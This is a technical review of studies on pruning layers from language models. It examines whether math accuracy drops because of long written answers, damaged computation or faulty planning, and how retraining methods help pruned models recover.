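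## Multiple choice, written-out answers and single-token arithmetic

Mathematics may seem to depend on critical layers only because a long written answer gives a damaged model more chances to make a mistake. If so, damaging those layers should also lower accuracy on knowledge questions when the model has to write out its answers, and the damaged model should still do arithmetic correctly when the answer is a single digit.

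### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. In the earlier example, raising the error rate from 2% to 10% per step cost 8 points on a one-step problem and 42 on an eight-step one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate falls to $s$:

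$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, this gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and fewer than 7 at 90%.

The effect is even stronger if one wrong token can spoil the answer. Over 150 tokens, lowering per-token accuracy from 99.9% to 99% would cut the success rate from 86% to 22%.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. To test how models behave in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would take 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

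The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier total was correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. These models were intact, whereas a damaged model writes more errors for its later steps to build on, so its accuracy could fall faster than $p^t$. However, a model sometimes corrects its own errors, and models trained to reason at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

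### The same questions, graded in three ways

GSM8K and MMLU differ in both subject and answer format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Song and colleagues removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and graded the same MMLU questions in three ways: by two kinds of likelihood scoring and by a written answer.

Under both kinds of likelihood scoring, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also hurt performance substantially. The questions were the same, so the difference can't come from one set requiring more reasoning than another. This is the best evidence that the form of the answer affects which layers seem important.

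Written answers differ from multiple choice in more than length, so length may not be responsible for the losses. The grading program has to recognise the answer's format, and the model has to choose each token from its whole vocabulary instead of from four options. Song and colleagues attribute the losses to multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency, but a model that could no longer state its choice clearly would produce the same pattern.

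An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from Llama 2 70B, choosing the block whose input and output were most alike. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed until they had removed close to half the layers, although next-token predictions grew steadily worse. They considered that the deeper layers might still perform complicated computations, or might be necessary when a model writes many tokens before answering.

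To separate the effect of computation from that of answer length, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned model write out its reasoning on MMLU before choosing an option. MMLU accuracy again stayed fairly flat at first as they removed layers, whereas accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which requires no writing, declined as soon as they removed any. They took this as initial evidence that computation matters more than answer length.

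Differences between the two studies help reconcile their MMLU results. Gromov and colleagues chose the layers that seemed easiest to remove from an 80-layer model, while Song and colleagues tested all the layers of much smaller models. Writing out an answer can depend on some middle layers and not on others. The intact Llama 2 also scored only about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning and about 69% without it, so its accuracy on the written test had less room to fall.

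HellaSwag is a weak example of reasoning, and Sun and colleagues cited it as a task that needs little of it. A simpler explanation for the decline in its score is that likelihood scoring adds up the probabilities of every token in each possible ending, so the score may follow the general quality of the model's predictions more closely than a choice between four letters does.

Song and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, using likelihood scoring. Removing a layer lowered accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, compared with about 30 on HellaSwag. On HellaSwag, only removing early layers lowered accuracy, whereas on MathQA removing middle layers did too. The model thus still used its middle layers for mathematics when it wrote nothing, although the losses were far smaller than on GSM8K. This may be partly because models solve few multi-step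 problems without writing out the steps, which leaves little accuracy to lose.

### How a small change grows

He, Sun and colleagues propose a mechanism for the gap between choosing an answer and writing one out in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026). They follow the effect of pruning from the final hidden state $h$ to the token scores (logits) $z = Wh$, and then to the probabilities $p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$. The temperature $T$ (1 by default) controls how random the choice of token is.

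The researchers removed the attention or feed-forward part of one layer at a time from Qwen 2.5 7B and applied $W$ and softmax to that layer's output. Hidden states and logits kept nearly the same direction, except at the first and last layers, but the probabilities often changed a lot. If $\Delta z$ is the change in the logits and $q$ the new probabilities, then for small changes

$$1 - \cos(z, z + \Delta z) \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta z_\perp \rVert^2}{2 \lVert z \rVert^2}$$

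$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

Here $\Delta z_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $z$, and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Only the first formula divides by the size of the logits, so a change that is small compared with the logits can still have a large effect on the probabilities.

For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 20 and 19, which give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If pruning changes the logits to 19.4 and 19.6, the new logit vector points in almost the same direction as the old one (cosine similarity 0.9995), but the probabilities become 45% and 55%, so the second token is now more likely. The second formula estimates a KL divergence of 0.14, close to the true value of 0.16.

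He and colleagues conclude that softmax amplifies the damage. The amplification matters more when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities than when it always picks the most likely one. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, and in the example the second token already had the higher logit, so a model that always picks the most likely token would make the same choice without softmax. The whole error is already in the logits, but cosine similarity is too coarse to detect it.

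The explanation for what happens over several tokens doesn't depend on this point. With eight attention parts removed, Qwen's outputs were much closer to the intact model's at the first token than at later ones. Both versions start from the same prompt. Once they write different tokens, attention in the damaged model draws on different text, which adds to the error caused by the missing parts.

A multiple-choice test avoids this because it ends at the first step, and it also compares only a few tokens. On multiple-choice prompts, the letters A to D mostly had low probabilities, so the model would probably have started its reply with something else. Pruning substantially changed which tokens were most likely, but the same letter often remained more likely than the other three. Likelihood scoring can therefore give full credit to a model that no longer writes the answer.

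### Writing without mathematics

This mechanism applies to any text a model writes, so it does not predict that mathematics will suffer more than other written answers. He et al. tested Mistral 7B on several kinds of task after removing the attention or feed-forward parts of eight layers. NQ-Open consists of factual questions with short answers, and NarrativeQA consists of questions about stories. The table gives scores in per cent.

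| Benchmark | What the model does | Intact | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 feed-forward parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Chooses | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| WinoGrande | Chooses | 78.8 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| NQ-Open | Writes a fact | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA | Writes about a story | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | Writes a solution | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Without the attention parts, Mistral kept 75% of its score on both GSM8K and NQ-Open but only 59% on NarrativeQA, so mathematics was not especially sensitive to their removal. The difference was between tasks where the model chose an answer and tasks where it wrote one, even though NQ-Open answers are usually only a few words long.

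Removing the feed-forward parts almost eliminated performance on every written task. Qwen's output under similar pruning shows what such a collapse can look like. With four attention or four feed-forward parts removed, Qwen still correctly solved the earlier GSM8K example about Natalia's clips. With eight attention parts removed, it produced a string of random characters, and with eight feed-forward parts removed, it repeated "your and your". A GSM8K score of zero is not evidence about arithmetic when the model can't write coherent text. The models that lost a single critical layer are more informative, because they still wrote fluent solutions.

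Even short written answers can reveal damage that multiple-choice tests miss. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B passages in nine languages and asked questions with short answers. They set half of the model's weights to zero using Wanda, a pruning method that targets individual weights instead of removing layers. Each question appeared in three forms. After adjusting for the different starting scores of the three forms, accuracy fell by 21% when the model wrote its own answer, by 10% when the prompt also listed four possible answers, and by 5% when the researchers scored the four answers by likelihood.

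The pruned model could often still produce the correct answer. On questions it still answered correctly in multiple-choice form but no longer in writing, the correct first token typically ranked third or fourth. When the model answered each question ten times with some randomness, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell from 57.0% before pruning to 56.3% after. When it always picked the most likely token, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%.

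Some of these losses may be due to wording. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The second answer counts as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century. Smaller Qwen3 models also lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a pruned model may no longer pick the correct answer even when it is listed. Zeroing scattered weights could also affect a model differently from removing whole layers.

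Part of the gap between MMLU and GSM8K therefore comes from having to produce an answer rather than choose one. This effect appears even in short replies, where few errors can accumulate.

### Sums with a one-digit answer

Shrestha and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic that needs only a one-token answer. They used 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, all with answers from 0 to 9, and counted a sum as correct if the right digit was the most likely next token. They removed one layer at a time and measured how accuracy and the log-probability of the right digit changed.

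Removing layers near the middle substantially lowered both measures, and these were largely the same layers whose removal lowered GSM8K accuracy. The model had written nothing before its answer, so the errors could not have come from an earlier mistake, and removing the layers must have impaired arithmetic itself.

*All for One* (2025) independently supports this with a gentler intervention on Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers. The intervention stopped the last token from using attention in one layer to retrieve information from the numbers and signs before it, and left the rest of the model intact. Intervening at layer 15 caused a large drop on every kind of sum in the study, and intervening at layer 16 affected all but two. Layer 15 is also one of the layers Llama 3.1 8B depends on most for GSM8K.

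A one-token answer can still require several steps inside the model. To work out (7 + 5) − 6, one has to find 12 first. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for such intermediate results in Llama 3.2 3B by applying the output matrix to its hidden states. They first became the most likely token between layers 16 and 27, always after a feed-forward sublayer rather than an attention sublayer. Errors can therefore still build up from layer to layer in one-digit sums, even though these sums prevent errors from building up in the text.

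Shrestha and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Removing a quarter of the layers cut first-token accuracy to about a third on average across Qwen, Mistral and Llama. For Qwen, they compared the first-token test with one in which the model wrote a reply to the same kind of sum. They removed the seven layers that changed the hidden state least, then retrained the pruned model on text from the intact one.

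| Test of Qwen 2.5 7B (accuracy in %) | Intact | Seven layers removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, first token | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Sum, written reply | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Missing closing bracket | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

Pruning lowered Qwen's accuracy by 59 points on the first-token test and 58 on the written test. If writing out the answers had added no further loss, accuracy on the written test would have fallen by the same proportion as on the first-token test, from 80% to about 31%. It fell further, to 22%. By this rough estimate, damage to the arithmetic itself accounts for 49 of the 58 points, and writing out the answers accounts for the other 9.

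The intact model scored 80% on written sums, which is surprisingly low for such easy problems. The program may have missed the right digit in some replies because of how it was written, so even the 9 points might not come from mistakes that built on each other.

### From single sums to word problems

If a GSM8K problem required four sums, each as hard as those in the first-token test, the intact Qwen would solve $0.96^4 \approx 85\%$ of the problems and the retrained one $0.74^4 \approx 30\%$. Their actual GSM8K scores were 89.4% and 29.4%. The loss from retraining would grow from 22 points on a single sum to 55 points over four.

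Arithmetic errors and answer length together probably do not explain the whole decline, despite the close match. If they did, nearly all the additional wrong answers should contain a calculation error, and most do not.

Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from each of the two models. The pruned model was again the retrained one. Logic errors include planning the wrong calculation. The pruned model makes many more mistakes overall, so the last two columns give estimated errors per 1,000 problems, calculated from the counts and the GSM8K scores.

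| Error | Intact, of 100 wrong answers | Retrained, of 100 wrong answers | Intact, per 1,000 problems | Retrained, per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 67 | 66 | 71 | 466 |
| Arithmetic only | 14 | 23 | 15 | 162 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| Format, or correct answer not found | 18 | 6 | 19 | 42 |

Errors of logic account for about two thirds of the decline in accuracy. Of the roughly 600 additional failures per 1,000 problems, about 395 are errors of logic only and about 180 involve arithmetic. The paper correctly emphasises that arithmetic errors rose as a share of wrong answers while the share of logic errors stayed the same, but the total number of wrong answers grew so much that there were also many more logic errors.

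Damaged models sometimes plan a solution correctly and then miscalculate, but most wrong answers in this sample had a faulty plan. The estimates are rough because they are based on 100 answers per model, judged by another model. Retraining may also have repaired arithmetic better than planning. An early slip can make the rest of a solution go wrong, so some errors of logic may be due to the solution's length.

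So the match between $0.74^4$ and the GSM8K score is probably a coincidence, unless accuracy on small sums tracks how reliably the model carries out any kind of step.

### Brackets and summaries

The bracket test in the earlier table suggests that pruning damages something broader than arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues used 200 Python expressions, each missing its last closing bracket, and the model had to supply a round, square or curly one. The answer is a single symbol and requires no calculation, but the model has to work out which opening bracket is still unmatched.

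After pruning, accuracy on nested brackets fell from 85% to 40%, only slightly above the 33% or so that the model would score by always supplying a bracket of a random kind. Retraining restored much of the arithmetic but raised the bracket score by less than 10 points. Neither long answers nor a special role for numbers can explain this result. It fits the view that middle and later layers matter for structured tasks in general, since tracking nested brackets and working out a sum both require combining several exact symbols.

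However, requiring exact symbols may not be enough to make a task fragile. Song and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on finding the value for a given key in a list of pairs, which requires exact retrieval but no calculation. Performance stayed nearly perfect when they removed any layer beyond the first few. But they scored the task by likelihood, which may have made it easier than having the model write out the value.

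Writing a summary requires many tokens but no exact calculation, the reverse of single-token arithmetic. In the single-layer tests by Shrestha and colleagues, scores on XSUM, a benchmark of very short news summaries, stayed largely stable unless the model's writing broke down altogether. If writing many tokens were enough to cause the damage, XSUM scores should have fallen at the same layers as GSM8K scores.

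The comparison is less decisive than it appears, because XSUM summaries are much shorter than most GSM8K solutions. A summary can also use different words and still score well.

Summarization scores don't always stay stable under heavier pruning either. The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept after losing about a quarter of its layers and being retrained in the same way.

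| Model | GSM8K | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 7 |

Only Qwen followed the expected pattern. Llama kept about the same share of both scores, and Mistral lost far more of its ability to summarise. The evidence that summaries are robust therefore comes mainly from experiments that remove one layer at a time.

### How much length explains, and a fairer test

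The grading method explains much of the contrast between MMLU and GSM8K. A damaged model can still choose correctly among four options when it can no longer write even a short correct answer, which makes general knowledge look more robust than it is. But trivia questions also require a written answer, and Nepal and colleagues found no critical layer for them, so the need to write an answer is not enough to explain the critical layers.

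Longer answers increase the damage, perhaps doubling it over a few steps, but only by compounding existing errors. For simple sums, most of those errors are present at the first token. For word problems, the audit suggests that planning fails more often than arithmetic, but no one-token test has yet shown whether planning also fails without a long answer.

A fairer test would vary calculation and answer length separately in the same model. For short answers, it could compare "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" with "How many legs does an insect have?" Both answers are 6, but only the first requires a calculation. For long answers, it could compare a written solution with a list of prices that the model has to copy exactly from a text of similar length. One wrong digit would make either answer wrong.

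The intact model should have similar accuracy on all four tasks, which should use the same rules for choosing and grading tokens. If length is the main problem, removing a middle layer should reduce accuracy on copying about as much as on solving, and barely change it on the two one-digit tasks. If calculation is the main problem, accuracy should fall on the sum and the solution but not on the other two tasks.

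The test of written solutions also needs a version in which earlier mistakes cannot spread. The researchers could supply a correct solution up to each intermediate result and have the damaged model fill in only the next number, much as Sinha and colleagues replaced earlier totals with correct ones. Comparing this accuracy with the score on complete solutions would measure how much errors accumulate. They could test planning the same way by having the model choose the next operation instead.

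Even this test would show only that a layer is necessary for calculation, not that the layers have to run in a particular order. To test whether order matters, the researchers would have to repeat it with neighbouring layers swapped.

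## Pruned models on long problems, and attempts to repair them

Engineers prune layers to make models cheaper and faster. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the models generated text about 1.3 times as fast. But many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so small errors can build up much more than they would in a GSM8K solution. Retraining after pruning might repair the damage.

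### Removing the deeper layers

The 2024 experiments by Gromov and colleagues made layer pruning look almost free on knowledge tests. To find the block of $n$ layers whose input and output were most alike, they measured the angle between the two at the last token of a text:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\big(\cos(h_l, h_{l+n})\big)$$

The distance $d$ is averaged over many texts. It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 when they are perpendicular. After removing a block, the researchers "healed" the model by briefly training it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

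MMLU accuracy held up until the researchers had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen models, and then fell to the level of guessing. GSM8K accuracy in Llama 2 70B did not hold up over any such range, which led them to suggest that the shallow layers store knowledge and the deeper ones perform computations such as mathematical reasoning.

These results are mostly about the later layers. In most of the models, the most similar layers were just before the last one. Removing layers backwards from the second-to-last worked almost as well as removing the most similar ones, if healing followed. In an 80-layer model, removing 40% of the layers this way takes out layers 47 to 78, at relative depths of 0.59–0.98.

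Retraining the pruned models ("healing") brought next-token loss close to its original level, even when their MMLU accuracy had collapsed. A low average loss on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that retraining has restored a particular ability.

### One, two or three missing layers

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested much lighter pruning on much longer problems in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*. They pruned Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 problems with long written reasoning. They tested both models on MATH500, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

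They compared three pruning methods. ShortGPT removes the layers with the lowest "block influence", which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. Reverse order removes layers starting from the second-to-last and moving backwards. LaCo merges similar neighbouring layers. The table lists the layers in order of removal, with their range of relative depths.

| Method | Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | s1.1-7B (28 layers) |
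|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | 20, 17, 21 (0.47–0.58) | 16, 17 (0.57–0.61) |
| Reverse order | 34, 33, 32 (0.89–0.94) | 26, 25 (0.89–0.93) |
| LaCo | 34, 33, 29 (0.81–0.94) | 22, 18 (0.64–0.79) |

Only ShortGPT removed layers near the centre of both models, and its choice depended on the text used to score the layers. Wang and colleagues used passages from books. If they had used MATH500 problems, ShortGPT would have removed layers 2, 3 and 1 of Qwen3-8B first.

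LaCo is closer to deletion than its name suggests. If $\theta_l$ stands for the weights of layer $l$, merging it with the next $m$ layers gives

$$\theta_l^* = \theta_l + \sum_{k=1}^{m} (\theta_{l+k} - \theta_l)$$

For a single pair, $m = 1$ and the result is $\theta_{l+1}$, so the model loses the earlier layer. For example, if layer 33 of Qwen3-8B absorbs layer 34, the model loses layer 33's original weights.

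Each model had a thinking budget, a limit on the tokens it could use for reasoning, which doubled in steps from 512 to 8,192. Accuracy normally rises with the budget, an effect called test-time scaling. Qwen3-8B largely kept this effect after losing one layer, and on GPQA it sometimes slightly outscored the intact model. With two or three layers missing, its accuracy dropped sharply and then levelled off as the budget grew. In the smaller s1.1-7B, removing one layer substantially weakened the effect, and with two removed, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the budget grew.

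The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME in per cent, averaged over the three pruning methods.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 10.7 |
| 2,048 | 35.9 | 10.7 |
| 4,096 | 37.4 | 12.2 |
| 8,192 | 44.8 | 14.8 |

Removing a second layer lowered accuracy by 30 points at the largest budget. In these runs, the model still gained 7 points from longer thinking, compared with about 10 for the model missing one layer, although Wang and colleagues say that scaling "completely collapses" at this point. The gain is hard to measure on 30 problems. In two other sets of runs with the same settings, accuracy with two layers missing did not rise steadily beyond 1,024 tokens.

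In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned reasoning model also lost the most accuracy on the hardest problems. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH500 and 14.0 on AIME. AIME problems need both more steps and harder ones, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

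Wang and colleagues also removed each layer in turn and found that almost every one mattered for AIME. They conclude that reasoning is spread widely across the layers. This seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues, who found that one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model s1.1-7B is built on, mattered far more than the rest for mathematics.

Both results can hold if most layers contribute a little to each step, because a layer whose removal barely affects short problems can then look critical on long ones. For example, if removing a layer lowers accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.5%, accuracy on the whole problem falls by about 2 points over five independent steps but about 45 points over 200.

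### Loops of self-doubt

The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. On an AIME problem, s1.1-7B with one layer missing correctly found that the prime number it needed was 17, but then wrote "17 divides 83521-17" over and over, which is true but doesn't help with the rest of the problem. On a MATH500 problem about the number $k$ in an equation, it found $k = 8$, which is part of the solution, and then kept returning to the negative values with "But wait, let me check again".

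Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. The table shows the percentage of looping answers.

| Model | Intact | Layers removed | ShortGPT | Reverse order | LaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 30 | 1 | 83 | 97 | 77 |
| s1.1-7B | 30 | 2 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 1 | 40 | 53 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 2 | 100 | 87 | 10 |

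Loops can't fully explain the failures. After LaCo merged two of its layers, Qwen3-8B looped no more than usual, but it never scored above 16.7% on AIME, even after some fine-tuning.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much loops and wrong answers each contribute to failures, although it removed individual weights instead of layers. It tested a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH500 problems from the two hardest levels, using only those the model had solved before pruning. At 50% sparsity, the model still solved 68% of them, never finished thinking on 19%, and finished with a wrong answer on 13%.

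Suppressing repetition didn't help either. Wang and colleagues took a model with one layer missing and penalised tokens it had already used. The strongest penalty lowered its AIME accuracy from 47.8% to 12.2%. Such a penalty also discourages necessary repetition, because a correct solution has to reuse the same numbers and symbols. They did not report the penalty's effect on the intact model.

### Fine-tuning on 1,000 and 10,000 examples

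Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the models by training them on the 1,000 problems used to make s1.1-7B, and on 10,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Training all the weights on the 10,000 problems worked best. It helped most when two or three layers were missing, but accuracy stayed well below that of the intact model, and the gap widened as the thinking budget grew.

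Fine-tuning almost eliminated exact loops, but the models still repeated the same reasoning in different words or followed a wrong approach to the end. An automated judge counted how often s1.1-7B checked its work, backtracked and set subgoals on AIME. Pruning reduced all three. After fine-tuning, checking and backtracking mostly returned to about their original frequency, but subgoals remained rarer and the model did not regain its original accuracy.

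When only one layer was removed, the training data itself may have lowered accuracy. After ShortGPT removed layer 20 from Qwen3-8B, AIME accuracy was 43.3% with LoRA training at the lowest learning rate, but 13.3% and 16.7% at the two highest rates. Fine-tuning the intact model on the same data would show how much of this loss is unrelated to pruning. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that retraining on a much larger scale could repair pruned models.

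### Training on the tested task

Shrestha and colleagues tried to repair pruned models by training them directly on GSM8K. They had each intact model write eight solutions to every training problem, then trained all the weights of its pruned version on about 54,000 of these solutions. The table gives accuracy on separate test problems, in per cent.

| Model | Layers removed | After pruning | Best after training | Intact |
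|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 2.1 | 65.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.9 | 51.5 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | – | 11.3 | 46.1 |

Qwen and Llama recovered a lot, but none of the models came close to its original score. Wrong solutions in the training data may have limited Mistral's recovery, since only 42.6% of its own solutions were correct, compared with 94.3% of Qwen's.

Pruned models can recover more than these scores show. With the same number of layers missing, Llama had reached 60.1% and Mistral about 18% after training on general instructions, which used less compute. Training on a narrower set of problems therefore doesn't necessarily restore more mathematical ability.

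More training on general instructions also helped. With seven layers removed by block influence, Qwen scored 29.4% on GSM8K after the standard retraining and 47.9% with about ten times as much data. But its score on a programming test fell from 31.5% to 20.6%, so the average over the written tasks hardly changed. Adding reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen from 33% to 42% of its original score, and Mistral from 40% to 61%. Mistral's accuracy then fell sharply when this training continued too long.

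Minitron, a publicly released model made from Llama 3.1 8B, had the most retraining of any model in the study. Its developers removed half the layers, choosing the contiguous block whose removal reduced accuracy the least, and trained the rest to imitate the original model on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. It also remained weak on sums with a one-token answer.

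Minitron lost twice as large a share of its layers as the other models, so the comparison shows little about how much retraining the others would need. Its developers reported better results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions, but the released version lacks that training. Shrestha and colleagues treat the comparison as suggestive evidence and do not claim that recovery is impossible.

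### Learning from the pruned model's own mistakes

The choice of training text matters as well as the amount. A pruned model trained on correct solutions is never trained to continue from its own errors. *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had the pruned model write its own training text. At every token, training moved the pruned model's next-token probabilities towards those of the intact model. The method kept the texts short at first, because most of the early ones ended in loops that taught the model very little.

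The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which lost layers 25 to 33 of its 36.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Pruned | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Trained on the intact model's answers | 32.8 | 12.2 |
| Trained on its own text | 62.7 | 42.0 |
| The same, with three times as much training | 72.7 | 55.2 |

Training the pruned model on its own text nearly doubled its GSM8K score compared with training it on the intact model's answers, and scores were still rising when training ended. Fine-tuning on fixed answers, as Wang and colleagues did, therefore probably understates how much a pruned model can recover. Performance on harder problems again recovered less. Recovery in mathematics also required mathematics prompts, since replacing them with more code and general prompts left GSM8K accuracy at only 8.0%.

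Some of the ability survived the pruning. With four layers removed and no retraining, the model solved 49.0% of GSM8K problems in a single attempt and 91.2% at least once in 64 attempts. On MATH500, the corresponding figures were lower, at 17.7% and 58.6%.

Pruning in small steps may cause less lasting damage. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) alternated light pruning with mathematics training in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*. They shrank Llama 3 8B to about 5 billion weights, and its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 52.5%. When they pruned the model all at once and then gave it the same training, its accuracy fell to 44.6%.

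However, this method removed only the last two layers and mostly narrowed the feed-forward networks in the others, so its results are only weak evidence about the effect of removing layers. The training also taught the models new mathematics. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 70.0% to 77.6% in the first few rounds, before further pruning lowered it again. A fair comparison would give the intact model the same training.

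### Whether middle or late layers matter more

The fine-tuning results of Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between removing middle layers and removing late ones. The table gives each model's best accuracy, in per cent, after LoRA training at five different learning rates. The researchers chose the best rate using the same tests reported in the table, so the scores are somewhat too high.

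| Two layers lost | Qwen3-8B on AIME | s1.1-7B on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT (middle) | 20.0 | 51.2 |
| Reverse order (late) | 56.7 | 13.2 |
| LaCo (merged) | 16.7 | 45.4 |

Removing two late layers hurt Qwen3-8B much less than removing two middle ones, but it hurt s1.1-7B much more. LaCo also modified late layers of Qwen3-8B, yet it did as much damage as removing the middle ones. Relative depth alone evidently doesn't predict which layers a model needs for long problems.

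The position of the critical layers may be a better guide. Shrestha and colleagues removed different numbers of layers from Qwen 2.5 7B and retrained it each time. The table shows the percentage of its original GSM8K score that the model kept each time.

| Layers removed | Taken from the end | Chosen one at a time for the least damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 94 |
| 3 | 79 | 90 |
| 5 | 42 | 82 |
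| 7 | 15 | 59 |

Removing layers from the end reaches layer 23, the critical layer that Nepal and colleagues identified, somewhere between the third and fifth removal, which is also where the score drops most steeply. Llama 3.1 8B, whose critical layers are near the centre, at 15 and 18, kept 63% of its score after losing eight layers from the end. The match is only suggestive, because other layers are removed at the same time, but it would explain why removing layers from the end harms mathematics so much more in one model than in the other.

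## Which layers build on each other when Llama 3.1 70B solves a problem

Csordás and colleagues directly measured which layers depend on which earlier ones, mostly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B as it processed GSM8K problems. Removing a layer and grading the final answer can show that a model needs the layer, but not which later layers depend on it. The researchers focused on mathematics because it had been the most sensitive to changes in the layers in earlier experiments.

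Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones generally scored higher, even after accounting for the size of their hidden states and feed-forward networks. The extra layers might help by allowing longer chains of computation, in which each layer builds on earlier results, or just by spreading the same work over more layers.

### Measuring one layer's effect on another

The researchers ran a text through the model and recorded the hidden states $h_l$. They then ran the same text again while skipping layer $s$, which gave new hidden states $\bar{h}_l$. The effect on a later layer $l$ is the relative change in what that layer adds to the stream:

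$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

For example, suppose layer $l$ normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when layer $s$ is missing. The difference has length 3, so the effect is 3/5, or 0.6. If layer $l$ adds the same vector with or without layer $s$, the effect is 0.

This measure includes indirect effects, because skipping layer 10 may change layer 30 only by changing layer 20. To find direct effects, the researchers subtracted layer $s$'s contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that layer. Directly linked layers were not necessarily close together.

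In a separate test, the researchers picked a position in the text, skipped layer $s$ only up to that position, and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layer $s$ still ran normally for those later tokens, so any change had to reach them through attention to earlier ones. A large effect would suggest that layer $s$ had computed something reusable, such as an intermediate result.

For every pair of layers, the study kept the largest effect on any token in any of the texts, because an average could hide a late layer that the model needs only for an occasional deep computation.

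### A change halfway up the stack

In Llama 3.1 70B, each layer's contribution was fairly steady in size relative to the residual stream through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply around the middle. The drop was largest for attention. Relative contributions grew again only in the last few layers.

Each layer's relative contribution should decline somewhat, because every layer adds to the same running sum. If each layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream's length after $l$ layers would be about $\sqrt{l}$. The relative contribution would fall from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.13 at layer 60. This decline is too gradual to explain a sharp drop at the middle.

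The layers' contributions changed direction at about the same depth. A contribution with negative cosine similarity to the residual stream removes some of what is already there, and one with positive similarity strengthens it. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the model removed information, while those in the second half strengthened what was present. Csordás and colleagues caution that, by this measure, a layer that erases one feature while writing another would appear only to erase.

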